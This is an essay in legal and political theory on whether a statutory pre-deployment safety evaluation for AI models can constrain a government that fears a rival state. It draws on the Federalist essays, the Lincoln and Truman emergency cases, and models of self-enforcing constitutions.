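# Whether a legal release gate for AI can bind a state in a rivalry for survival

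## What a release gate is and what it means for one to bind a state

A release gate is a rule that forbids anyone from deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) model until it has passed a stated safety evaluation. Deploying a model means letting people outside the laboratory that built it use it, whether by selling access, publishing the model's files or giving it to an army. In the evaluation, examiners might try to get the model to help with a biological weapon, or test how well it can break into a practice network, and then compare the results with a limit set in advance. Medicines regulators have run similar gates for decades, keeping new drugs off the market until their trial results are available.

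Applied to a company, such a rule is ordinary regulation. It is harder to apply when the government itself wants to use the model early because it believes a hostile state is about to deploy one first. The government would then have to enforce its own rule against itself.

### The two-month case

Suppose a country's law bars deployment of any advanced model until its evaluation is complete. A company there has built a model that the defence ministry badly wants, but the evaluation needs two more months. Intelligence officers then tell the head of government that a rival state will field an equally capable model within that time. This case and the details added to it below are hypothetical.

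The law in this story is a release gate. If the head of government does not want to wait, she has three ways around it, which differ legally.

She can use a waiver, which is a lawful decision to let a model through without meeting the gate's requirements, made under a power the rule itself grants. In the two-month case, the law contains a national-security exemption and she signs it. She can commit a breach, which means letting the model through with no lawful power to do so. In that version of the case, the law contains no exemption, but she orders the company to switch the model on for the ministry anyway. Or she can arrange a bypass, which means getting the forbidden result in a way the rule does not cover. If the law covers only commercial models, for example, the ministry can copy the model into a classified programme and run it there. A waiver usually leaves a signature, and a breach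 means somebody has broken the law. A bypass may do neither, so a country could have no waivers or breaches on record and still be running an untested model in its command centres.

A rule binds a state when the state acts differently than it would have without the rule. The law binds the state if the head of government would otherwise have deployed the model on the first day, but waits the two months because of the law. If she would have waited anyway, out of caution or because the model was not ready, the law did not bind the state, even if she complied with it fully.

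Much apparent obedience fails this strict test. *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) sets out the view of the "realist" school of international relations, which holds that states follow power and interest. On that view, much compliance with international law is a "coincidence of interest". Most states refrain from genocide because they have no wish to commit it, and many parties to the treaty against nuclear proliferation have neither a use for the bomb nor the means to build one. The paper finds the same pattern in constitutional law, where many rules "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening". But it also gives cases that pass the test. Popular American presidents leave office at the end of their second term, and populous American states accept having no more senators than tiny ones.

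Years of compliance with a release gate are weak evidence that it binds states if no government has wanted to pass it early.

### Companies are the easy half

Whether a gate binds companies is a separate question from whether it binds the state, though people who argue about AI regulation often confuse the two. A state can punish a company. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Congress had not enacted by February 2026, a developer that deployed an advanced model without taking part in federal testing would pay at least $1 million a day. The government could enforce the fine through courts, marshals and the seizure of assets. A very rich company might still decide to pay, but the government could raise the fine high enough to deter it.

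When the gate applies to a government instead of a company, a fine on a ministry moves money from one public account to another. The police answer to the executive, and in most countries prosecutors do too. The evaluator is often a government body as well (the Senate bill gives the job to the Department of Energy), and a government that controls the evaluator may not need to break the rule. It can in effect bypass the gate by cutting the tests short and having the evaluator declare a pass.

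Goldsmith and Levinson draw the line in the same place, between ordinary domestic law, which the state administers and enforces against private people and firms, and law that governs the state itself, which includes both constitutional and international law. The article's main claim is that constitutional law lacks an outside enforcer just as international law does, though lawyers tend to treat only international law as dubious for that reason. No body above the state makes it comply, and courts cannot fill that role because they are part of the government and control neither the budget nor the army. Goldsmith and Levinson borrow the political theorist Stephen Holmes's question, "why do people with guns obey people without guns?" Levinson (2024) later devoted a book, *Law for Leviathan*, to what it takes to make the state the subject of law when it is normally the source.

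A release gate does not quite fit this scheme, because it would normally be a statute and not a clause of a constitution. Goldsmith and Levinson classify cases in which ordinary statutes apply to state officials as "intermediate". The source of a statute is clearer than that of constitutional or international law, but a statute is no easier to enforce against the state. Even if a gate sets the exact date on which a model may go into service, nobody stronger than the government can make its head comply.

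So a gate could bind every AI company in a country and still leave the state free. The question from here on is whether it can also bind the state.

### Prevent, delay, or raise the price

A rule can bind without making an act impossible. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter by the philosopher Jon Elster, describes why and how people restrict their own freedom. The title refers to the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. Elster writes that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes in their own preferences, and the habit of abandoning a plan when the time comes to act on it. They can remove an option altogether, make it more burdensome, or make it available only after a delay.

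All three apply to a gate. A rule binds most strongly when it prevents the act. A statute can rarely do this alone, because deleting the waiver clause removes only the lawful way through, and the state would still be able to break the rule or bypass the gate. Prevention would need something more, such as an independent body that holds the only copy of the model until the tests are done.

A weaker rule delays the act. Suppose the law in the two-month case allows a waiver that takes effect 21 days after signature. The head of government signs on the first day, and the model goes into service three weeks later than she wanted. The state still behaves differently for those three weeks, which give the evaluators more time for testing and the intelligence officers time to find out whether they were right.

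The third strength, discouraging leaders from skipping the evaluation, is the hardest to see in a single case. If a leader must publish a waiver under her own name and does so at once, the model goes into service on the same day as it would have with no law. Judged by that decision alone, the gate seems to have failed. But suppose ten such moments arise over twenty years, and without a gate leaders would have skipped the evaluation every time. Because they must publish a waiver, they skip it only twice, when they think the stakes justify doing so, and wait the other eight times. The rule bound the state eight times out of ten, but the public record shows only the two waivers. A gate that leaders sometimes waive can therefore still bind, by delaying a release or by discouraging waivers, and the number of waivers alone is weak evidence of how well it does so.

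Elster came to doubt that Ulysses is the right model for politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the book that contains the chapter, he recalls an objection from his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that political actors only want to bind others, never themselves. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-makers mainly bind themselves. A release gate can likewise bind people who didn't choose it. In the two-month case, "the state" is both a legislature that passed the law some years ago and a head of government who has to live with it now. She may never have agreed to the law, so nobody can assume she wants it to hold.

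### When a leader keeps the rule

The simplest explanation of why she would keep it comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected value to him is greater than what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, differences in costs and benefits are enough to explain why some people offend and others don't, without assuming that offenders have a special psychology.

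Applied to a gate, this takes three quantities. Let G be the gain the leader expects from breaking the rule, compared with waiting. Let p be the chance that somebody catches her and punishes her for it, and let S be the size of the punishment, measured on the same scale as the gain. Breach is then worth G minus p times S, and waiting is worth zero. She keeps the rule when

p × S ≥ G.

Suppose the leader values a two-month head start at 30 points, on whatever private scale she uses to weigh security, reputation and office. If the breach came out and her parliament acted on it, she would lose her coalition, which she values at 50 points. She puts the chance of that at 40 per cent. The expected punishment is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, less than the 30 she stands to gain, so she breaks the rule. If she put the chance at 60 per cent, the expected punishment would equal the gain and the gate would just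 hold.

By this formula, the gate changes her conduct, and so binds her, only when G is between zero and p × S. If G is zero or less, she has no reason to deploy early, and her compliance is the coincidence of interest described above. If G is greater than p × S, she breaks the rule. Raising p or S widens the range in which the gate binds.

In this arithmetic, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker reports that people with experience of the courts commonly think the chance matters more. For a state, the chance looks like the weak point in any case, since the leader can often classify the evidence. p is the chance that somebody discovers the breach and that somebody then acts on it, so it is zero for a breach that every newspaper reports but no parliament punishes.

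The formula is crude because it treats the leader as indifferent to risk, leaves out any sense of duty to the law, and reduces a cabinet, a general staff and an election to one person's calculation. It does clarify disagreements about gates, which are usually about the size of p or S, or about how far a threat to the state's survival changes the whole calculation. All three numbers, including G, are the leader's own estimates.

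### Existential rivalry as a belief

An existential rivalry is a contest in which a state's leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that losing could end the state or its independence.

Americans have overestimated a rival's weapons before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and some weeks later the same type of rocket put the first satellite into orbit. By 1959 and 1960, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), the American public believed that the Soviets had a dangerous and growing lead in such missiles. The Soviets had no such lead. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, President Eisenhower and his defence secretaries, who would have had to act on the fear, understood the nuclear balance better than many of the critics who raised the alarm. Still, Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in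 *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, argue that mistaken fears about rivals' technology have led the United States to rush into weapons it did not necessarily need. They also call the threats from China and Russia very real.

The belief is common in discussions of AI, but its strength varies. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the American government's July 2025 action plan as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, who gains overwhelming economic and military advantages. That is a claim about dominance, which a country can lose and still survive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the stronger claim in a 2024 essay, writing that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him among many others and argues that the picture misreads China,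 whose main national AI strategy is about spreading applications through the economy and does not mention superhuman AI. That is decent evidence of China's declared priorities, but weaker evidence of what a secret programme might be doing, which is what the intelligence officers in the two-month case claim to know.

The first consequence for the law is that a false alarm strains a gate as much as a true one, because G is the leader's own estimate. If she believes the rival is two months away, she is just as tempted to breach the gate even if the rival is actually three years away or not racing.

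The second concerns waivers. If a clause allows one "when national survival is at stake", the person who wants the waiver in practice decides whether that condition is met, usually by relying on secret reports that no court or newspaper can check. Some of the people who influence her may also have an interest in what she decides. Transformer recounts that a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fought a Californian bill on pre-release safety testing in 2024 by warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer also cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a vast secret AI project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

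Still, a legislature should not write a release gate on the assumption that the leader's fear will be false. Sometimes the rival really will be two months away, and the drafters can't know in advance when that will be the case. They can decide whom the leader must convince before the model is released, and how much time the others get to check what she has been told.

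## The argument that written limits do not hold

In 1787, opponents of the proposed American constitution objected that it did not forbid a permanent professional army in peacetime. They feared that a national government would turn such an army on its own citizens. A peacetime ban on armies resembles a release gate in that it would stop a government from fielding something its rivals may already have. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison replied in the Federalist essays, a newspaper series in favour of the constitution, that such a ban would fail as soon as the country felt threatened, and that having written it down would then do harm of its own.

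### Parchment in 1787 and 1788

Madison's *The Federalist 48* (1788) uses the phrase "parchment barriers" in a discussion of the separation of powers that has little to do with war. Madison asked whether it was enough to define the powers of the legislature, the executive and the courts on paper and trust "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He thought it was not, and he worried most about the legislature. One of his two examples was Pennsylvania, where an official council reviewed the state's record in 1783 and 1784. The council found that the assembly had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, which the state constitution required, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. Madison conceded that the war with Britain explained some of the violations, but he blamed most of them on a badly designed government. His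 remedy was to give each branch some power over the others.

Madison wrote in *The Federalist 41* (1788) that "it is in vain to oppose constitutional barriers to the impulse of self-preservation." He reasoned that the attacker's strength determines what the defender needs, so a constitution that cannot limit other nations' armies cannot sensibly limit its own country's. If one ambitious nation keeps a disciplined army, even its most peaceful neighbours have to do the same. Checks between the branches of government help little here, because all the branches may want the army at once.

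Hamilton described a dilemma in limiting peacetime armies in *The Federalist 25* (1787). If the constitution forbade only "keeping up" an army in peacetime, the national government would judge when the danger that had justified raising it was over, and could keep its troops for as long as it claimed to be worried. If the constitution forbade raising an army at all before war came, the country would have to wait for an invasion before it could prepare for one. The same dilemma applies to the law in the two-month case. If the law has an exemption for national survival, the head of government decides for herself whether it applies, and if it has none, she has to wait while the rival deploys.

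Hamilton cited recent cases of states breaking written limits. Pennsylvania's bill of rights declared that the state ought not to keep up standing armies in peacetime, yet the state had just resolved to raise troops over disorders in one or two counties. Massachusetts had raised troops against a rebellion without waiting for the consent of Congress, as required by the Articles of Confederation, the compact then joining the states. Hamilton also cited ancient Sparta, where no man could serve twice as admiral. When Sparta's allies demanded Lysander, who had already held the post, the Spartans gave him the real command but called him vice-admiral. This bypassed the rule, but it counts slightly against Hamilton, because Spartans who cared nothing for the rule would not have bothered with the false title.

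### Why an unkeepable rule does harm

Madison called such rules "worse than in vain", because a constitution that forbids what survival requires makes violations necessary, and each violation is then a precedent for unnecessary ones. On this view, a legislature that tries such a rule risks more than its failure. Hamilton warned "wise politicians" against restrictions "that cannot be observed" for the same reason. He argued that every breach, even a justified one, weakens rulers' respect for the constitution and helps a later ruler whose plea of necessity is weaker or false. In his letter *To Thomas Jefferson* of October 1788, Madison applied the point to bills of rights, advising against absolute restrictions where emergencies might overrule them, since "after repeated violations in extraordinary cases, they will lose even their ordinary efficacy".

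A gate holds when p × S, the chance of punishment times its size, is at least as large as the gain from breach. Suppose a leader breaks the gate in a real emergency, nearly everyone agrees that she was right, and nobody punishes her. If her successor sees this and lowers his estimate of the chance of punishment from 60 per cent to 40, while its size stays at 50 points, the largest gain from breach at which the gate still holds falls from 30 points to 20. The gate then fails in cases where it used to hold, including some that are not emergencies.

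The two men offered little evidence for this claim. Hamilton wrote in December 1787 that Massachusetts was still paying a corps of troops, but according to a note in the modern edition of his essay, the governor had discharged them all from the affected counties by mid-September. In this case, then, the state ended its emergency measure within months. The founders gave too few examples to establish whether excused breaches usually spread.

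### Posner and Vermeule's version

The best-known modern version of this argument is *The Executive Unbound* (2011), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. They write about the presidency in calm times as well as crises. Two critical reviews, Huq's *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012) and Mortenson's *Law Matters, Even to the Executive* (2014), set out the argument in detail.

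1. A crisis calls for speed, secrecy and unified command, which the executive has.
2. Legislatures and courts lack these advantages, and they also lack the information to judge what the executive is doing.
3. Legislators and judges know this, so they defer. Congress grants broad new powers after the crisis has begun, and the courts lag far behind.
4. Statutes passed in advance do not make up for this, because they contain exceptions and vague standards, and because a president can violate them and see what the other branches do about it.
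5. Politics, and not law, therefore limits the executive.

Posner and Vermeule think that presidents are still limited by their need for voters' trust. Voters cannot see the secret reports, so they cannot easily tell whether a president is acting in good faith. A president who wants their trust has to do things that a dishonest president would lose too much by doing, such as disclosing information or sharing power with opponents. On this view, the head of government in the two-month case might well wait for the evaluation, but she would do it to keep the voters' trust. Because she would have waited without the law, the gate would not have bound her by the strict test.

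People who make this argument rely on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party. In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt used "the exception" to mean a situation that existing law does not, and perhaps cannot, anticipate. No drafter can list in advance the facts of an extreme emergency, so somebody has to decide that one exists. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever makes that decision, and held that the same person also decides, without legal limit, how to respond. He had contempt for emergency clauses that tried to limit the executive with phrases such as "public safety", which he thought too vague to limit anyone.

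Schmitt then made a much larger claim, that law never really limits the person deciding, even in ordinary times, because applying a general rule to a particular case always needs a decision that the rule does not contain. Huq reads Posner and Vermeule as turning Schmitt into ordinary political science while rejecting his exaggerations, since they think that politics restrains even the person who decides. Mortenson thinks they keep more of the larger claim than they admit, and he answers it by arguing that a person can have discretion within bounds. After the attacks of September 2001, Jack Goldsmith, co-author of *Law for States*, headed the office that gives the American executive its legal advice. Under heavy pressure from the White House, he and his colleagues spent months looking for a lawful way to run an important counterterrorism programme and found none.

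Schmitt's narrower point is the main concern for a release gate. A waiver that applies "when national survival is at stake" is elastic in just the way he described. A rule that nobody may deploy a model until a named test is complete lacks that elasticity, so a leader who ignores it will find it harder to claim that she has complied.

### Objections, premise by premise

Legislatures can act quickly. Congress authorised military force seven days after the 2001 attacks and passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, about a month later. Mortenson points out that both laws gave the president less than he had asked for. Huq begins with a scene from September 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, when Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to the Speaker of the House and begged for legislation. Paulson's department understood this urgent, technical subject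 far better than Congress did, but he still needed its votes.

Paulson needed Congress because he needed money. A head of government who wants to switch on a finished model may need nothing from the legislature, so the example applies only in part. The courts' record is also weaker support for relying on them to enforce a gate than to protect the prisoners Mortenson has in mind. He considers the Supreme Court reasonably prompt for ruling on the detention of terrorism suspects less than three years after they sued, but a two-month head start would be long over by then.

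On secrecy, Mortenson relies on Goldsmith, who writes in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that more than a hundred executive officials, about ten of them lawyers, typically weigh in before a covert action goes ahead. Some of these officials leak, so a leader who secretly breached a gate would have to trust many people to keep quiet, though that is easier for two months than for ten years.

Huq's best objection is that judges and legislators defer to the executive by choice, since judges can issue injunctions in time and Congress can refuse money. Presumably they defer because they accept that the executive knows best, but that is an empirical question, and he finds no evidence on it in the book. He also suspects that they may come to believe they are incompetent because prominent scholars keep saying so. One of his examples of resistance is President Obama's plan to empty the prison at Guantánamo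 Bay, which Congress blocked by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on transfers. But in that fight, resisting the president looked like the safe choice for the country. Legislators who made a leader wait while a rival deployed would seem to be taking the risk themselves, so Guantánamo is poor evidence that they would do it.

The remaining claim is that politics constrains presidents and law does not. Huq argues that Posner and Vermeule build this conclusion into their model by assuming that officials care about policy results and never about whether the means are legal. On that assumption, law will always look weaker than politics. Huq regards law and politics as complements, because a statute can settle whose agreement the president needs, and the president's opponents can then use that statute.

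Mortenson describes a case where a law seems to have changed conduct against a president's wishes. In 2005 Congress restricted how American officials could treat detainees. President Bush signed the law with a statement reserving his powers as commander in chief, which implied that he might not follow it. The Central Intelligence Agency stopped its interrogation programme anyway, and refused to resume the old methods without new legal assurances, which never came. The officers may have respected the law or may have feared prosecution. Either way, the law changed what they did, even though the White House wanted them to carry on. This is good evidence, though the programme had already run for years.

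Mortenson also argues that political backlash often depends on illegality. He cites Goldsmith's suggestion that Americans objected to Bush's secret surveillance programme more because it seemed illegal than because they disliked the policy. He adds that they reacted more mildly in 2013 to revelations about surveillance that looked more plausibly lawful. This evidence is weak, as he partly admits. In the polling he cites, 37 per cent of Democrats approved of surveillance under Bush and 64 per cent under Obama, while Republican approval fell from 75 per cent to 52. Much of the public may have been reacting to the president's party. Survey experiments can separate the effects of party and legality better than this comparison can.

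Posner and Vermeule concede that when a framework statute is very specific, violating it "may itself create a political cost for the president". Mortenson thinks this undermines their argument, because the political cost then comes partly from the law. The concession matters for release gates because a gate with a named test and a named evaluator would be about as specific as a statute can be.

### Lincoln in 1861 and Truman in 1952

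Two American presidents collided with judges during emergencies, and only one of them obeyed.

In April 1861, days after the Civil War began, a mob in Baltimore attacked Union soldiers on their way to Washington, and Marylanders burned railway bridges to keep more from coming. With the capital nearly cut off, Abraham Lincoln authorised his commanding general to suspend habeas corpus along the route. Habeas corpus is a prisoner's right to have a judge decide whether the imprisonment is lawful. In May soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of helping to destroy the bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to produce him, and the commander at Fort McHenry refused. Taney sent a marshal, but the soldiers would not let him in. In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend the right, and he had the opinion sent to Lincoln. The army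 held Merryman in the fort for several more weeks.

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike was due. He argued that a stoppage would endanger the soldiers at the front. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no power to seize the mills. He gave them back at once, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed.

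Lincoln acted much as Madison had predicted. Madison told Jefferson that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent" the suspension of habeas corpus. Lincoln's emergency in 1861 was also much graver than Truman's. Lincoln faced the break-up of the state and an enemy within reach of his capital, while Truman was fighting a war thousands of miles away that the United States could have lost and survived. On these facts alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that leaders obey courts until survival is at stake.

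Lincoln's and Truman's situations differed in more than the gravity of the threat. The constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus in cases of rebellion or invasion when public safety requires it, but does not say plainly who may order it. Lincoln claimed that power and Taney thought it belonged to Congress, but nobody disputed that it existed. Truman had no such clause, and Congress had considered and rejected a presidential seizure power in 1947. Lincoln acted while Congress was away, and in 1863 it expressly authorized him to suspend habeas corpus. Truman invited Congress to act, but it did not. Lincoln could ignore a judge by leaving a prisoner in a fort full of soldiers. The companies' own managers still ran the mills Truman had seized, so to defy the court he would have had to replace them or force them to obey. Taney ruled alone, while a majority of the full court ruled against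 Truman. With two cases and this many differences, nobody can say how much of the contrast came from the gravity of the threat.

The steel case is still hard to explain if only politics limits presidents. Truman and the seizure were both unpopular, but he had held on to the mills for weeks despite that. He had also announced in March that he would not run again. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, and he gave up the mills that day. Posner and Vermeule could reply that the ruling made defiance politically ruinous. It probably did, but that supports Huq's point that law and politics work together.

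Both cases suggest that courts are not always too slow. Taney ruled within days of the arrest, and the steel companies got a final judgment in under eight weeks, less than the delay in the two-month case. But both presidents had acted in public, so the prisoner's lawyer and the steel companies knew they had something to sue over. If a government quietly put an untested model into service, its citizens might not know they had anything to sue over.

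The two cases also give some evidence that one breach can become a precedent for another, much as Hamilton feared. In 1861, during the Civil War, Lincoln seized railway and telegraph lines without any statute. Chief Justice Vinson, in a dissent that spoke for three of the nine justices in the steel case, cited that seizure 91 years later as an apt precedent for Truman's order in a labour dispute.

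### What text might still do

Taney's reading of the clause was the better known, but he had no soldiers to enforce it, and Merryman stayed in custody. None of the objections above refutes this part of Madison's argument, that a written limit cannot enforce itself. Mortenson himself agrees that law works only if people in power care about it.

Madison still saw a use for written limits. In *The Federalist 41* he praised the clause that bars Congress from appropriating money for armies for more than two years at a time. The clause permits armies, but their funding lapses unless Congress renews it, so a president who wants to keep his troops has to ask Congress for more. A desperate president can get around even that, as Lincoln did in 1861 when he spent Treasury money that Congress had not appropriated. He defended the spending in a message to Congress in May 1862, after the House of Representatives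 had censured his former war secretary over it.

Madison's letter to Jefferson also describes two uses a bill of rights might have in a republic, where no outside force is there to enforce it. Its principles may gradually become part of public feeling and so "counteract the impulses of interest and passion". And if rulers abuse their power against the wishes of the majority, the text gives people "a good ground for an appeal to the sense of the community". Both uses depend on people being willing to act on the text. Madison's habeas corpus example was harder, because there the public is as frightened as the government and wants the rule set aside.

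## How a rule can hold without an outside enforcer

A court's ruling also needs someone to uphold it, as Taney found when the army refused to produce Merryman. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) raises the same difficulty about Madison's remedy, the separation of powers. A legislature can block a president only as long as powerful people keep treating its votes as binding, and the rule that they are binding is part of the constitution too. Madison never explained why a leader who would ignore a rule about what the government may do would respect a rule about who decides. Levinson also doubts that politicians defend their own branch, because they win support by getting policies through. Legislators from the leader's own party may want the model as much as she does.

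Without an outside court or legislature to enforce it, a rule can last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that those in power keep it because they expect others to react in ways that would leave them worse off if they broke it. Economists and political scientists have worked out how this can happen.

### One ruler and two groups

The best-known model is in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997), in which protecting rights is a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can wrong either. He fails only if both resist.

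This example uses invented numbers. Each group starts the year with 10 points, and holding office is worth 6 points to the ruler. If he wrongs a group, he takes 4 points from it. A group that resists loses 1 point, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler gets nothing and loses his office, and a new ruler takes over on the same terms. Suppose he wrongs group A.

| What the groups do | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
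|---|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Only A resists | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Only B resists | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Both resist | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If they play only once, B doesn't resist, because whatever A does, B has 10 points if it keeps quiet and 9 if it resists. A can work this out, so it doesn't resist alone, and the ruler keeps what he took.

If the game repeats every year, B has to think about its own turn as the victim. Suppose that once B abandons A, the groups never help each other again, and the ruler picks his victim each year by tossing a coin. B then loses 4 points in half of the years, or 2 a year on average. If B values each year at 80 per cent of the one before, those future losses amount to 8 points today. B loses only 1 point by helping A, so it helps. The ruler expects both groups to resist, so he leaves them alone and gets only the 6 points that come with office.

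But the repeated game has another stable outcome. The ruler wrongs A every year and never touches B. B has no losses to fear, so it doesn't help A, and A has no reason to resist alone. B would like this arrangement even more if the ruler shared what he took with it. Both outcomes are equilibria, which means nobody can do better by changing course alone. The ruler, the groups and the payoffs are the same in both, but p, the chance of punishment in the formula p × S ≥ G, is 1 when the groups stand together and 0 when the ruler has divided them.

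The outcome depends on what each group expects of the other. By resisting, A gains 3 points if B joins in and loses 1 if B does not, so A should resist when it thinks the chance of B joining is better than one in four. B may not agree that the ruler did anything wrong, since a tax that A regards as robbery may look fair to B. Weingast writes in his abstract that such asymmetries between citizens are hard to resolve "in a decentralized manner", that is, with each group left to work things out for itself.

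A written limit can help here. If both groups have agreed in advance that the ruler may not tax without a vote, and he does, each group knows that he has broken the agreement and that the other group knows it too. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) calls such limits focal points, which help citizens coordinate against officials who overstep. This is one way the public appeal that Madison described to Jefferson could succeed, because people who have force would know from the text when to use it and that others would probably do the same.

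A rule can hold in this way under four conditions:

1. The groups that could stop the leader see the breach.
2. The line is clear enough for them to agree that it is a breach.
3. Each group expects enough of the others to react.
4. For each group, reacting is worth what it costs, counting what the group would lose later by staying out.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. A newspaper can publish proof of a breach that everyone recognises, and legislators may still do nothing because each expects no one else to act.

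### Lower stakes and a shared calendar

The fourth condition depends on how much people have to lose. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, concluded that constitutional democracy in the United States enforced itself by about 1800, except over slavery. In their theory, as Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains it, people who think a government threatens their property and well-being will often support action outside the constitution to stop it. A constitution that limits what any government may do lowers the stakes, so the losers of an election can accept the result.

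The election of 1800 is one of Weingast's examples of a limit on government that held. President John Adams's government had prosecuted its critics under the Sedition Act of 1798. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Weingast says that enough voters from Adams's own Federalist party switched sides to remove him because they thought the party's use of power was illegitimate. Here group B came to the aid of group A, but voters change sides for many reasons, and one election can't show that objection to the party's use of power was the main one.

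The slaveholding states had relied on a rule that balanced slave and free states in the Senate. Weingast writes on his *American Civil War Project* page that this rule had broken down by 1860, that slaveholders saw Lincoln's party as a direct threat to their economy, and that eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded. They would not accept the result of a lawful election when they thought they could lose so much by it.

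A legislature can lower some of the stakes of a release gate. For example, a leader has less reason to break the law if an evaluation must end within sixty days than if it could go on for years. But Mittal and Weingast's remedy limits what a government can do to its own citizens. No domestic law limits what a hostile state will do with its model, which is the source of most of the fear in the two-month case.

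Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, examines the first condition, that people see the breach. He asks why the threat of revolt, if it can make a ruler hold elections, can't make him govern well without them. The answer depends on what citizens can see. In the models in Fearon (2006), a draft of the same article, a ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens each year and keeps the rest. Citizens can protest at some loss to themselves, and the ruler falls only if enough of them do. If everyone sees the whole division, citizens can hold him to a fair one, though there is also an equilibrium in which he takes everything and nobody protests because nobody expects others to join. If each citizen sees only his own share and small protests go unnoticed, a citizen who gets nothing can't tell whether the ruler robbed everybody or only him, and the bad equilibrium is the only one left.

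An election on a known date avoids this problem because everybody notices at once if the ruler cancels it. Fearon finds a second advantage when citizens judge a ruler by results that depend partly on luck. Without elections, they must sometimes revolt against a ruler who did nothing wrong, because otherwise the threat of revolt would not deter misconduct. Elections let them vote him out instead and revolt only if he refuses to leave.

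A release gate lacks the first of these advantages, because it forbids something instead of requiring it. Everyone would notice a cancelled election, but not a model running secretly in a ministry. Drafters could borrow Fearon's device by adding a duty with a date, such as requiring the evaluator to appear before the legislature every second Monday and say whether anyone is already using the model. If the evaluator failed to appear or refused to answer, every legislator would learn of it at the same moment.

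Outsiders can also supply the signal. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a study of international election observers, found that protests after elections were more likely and lasted longer when observers had criticized the vote. It also argues that credible observers discredit the protests of sore losers. Both effects would help a gate, since the opposition in the two-month case might allege a breach whether or not one had occurred.

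### Reliance, replacement and duty

Levinson lists further reasons why people keep rules they dislike. One is the difficulty of replacing them. Opponents of the American constitution accepted it soon after losing the fight over ratification, largely because they thought even a bad law was better than none. People also build careers, companies and alliances around a rule, and they resist any change that would make those investments worthless. Finally, some rules create groups that benefit from them and so defend them. Levinson's example is the trading of pollution permits. Economists may think it less efficient than a carbon tax, but permit traders have a reason to lobby for keeping it.

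A gate could gain support in the same way. Testing firms would lose business if it were abolished, and laboratories that had waited for approval would object if a competitor released a system without it. These interests take years to develop, so a gate is probably weakest when it is new.

Levinson also thinks that institutions that make many decisions tend to last longer than single policies. For example, faculty members who disagree about whom to hire may accept an appointments committee even when it picks someone they oppose, because they expect to win on other occasions and want to avoid fighting over every post. By this reasoning, an evaluation agency that rules on dozens of models a year is harder to disregard than a ban on one model, because a company that resents one ruling still wants the agency to rule on its competitors' models.

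Louis Michael Seidman, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2012, accepted most of this but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if fear of retaliation, habit and vested interests constrain politicians, these forces would do so with or without a constitution, so Levinson had shown that constitutions are unnecessary. This objection is also serious for a gate, because the statute did nothing if the laboratory's staff and the coalition partners would have stopped the head of government anyway.

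Seidman grants that a text can serve as a focal point, and that seems to be the main thing a statute adds. He objects that old texts gradually stop fitting the world they govern. A gate could become outdated much faster than a constitution, since examiners may learn nothing about next year's models from a test that is hard for this year's. A law that names an evaluator and requires a signed report will probably last longer than one that names a particular test.

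All these explanations rely on self-interest. Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replies that Levinson overlooks political morality. Drawing on Aristotle, Chafetz argues that some people keep constitutional rules because they feel morally obliged to be ruled by the community's decision about the public good. Levinson had doubted that such feelings explain much. He wrote that officials who want to do right will not always put obeying the law above the good they think they could do by breaking it, as when Lincoln put saving the Union first. Chafetz and Levinson can both be right about different people. A sense of duty might make an official refuse an order that self-interest would lead her to obey, and a group that counts on a few such people will expect more people to join it when it resists.

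### What each group would see

Suppose the head of government in the two-month case orders a breach. At least four groups might react.

The laboratory's staff are the first to see a breach of the gate. An engineer has to copy the model to the ministry's machines, and colleagues who work with the evaluators know that the tests are unfinished. They can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. But the order is probably secret, so anyone who talks may go to prison, and each engineer may know only part of what is happening, much like Fearon's citizens who see only their own share.

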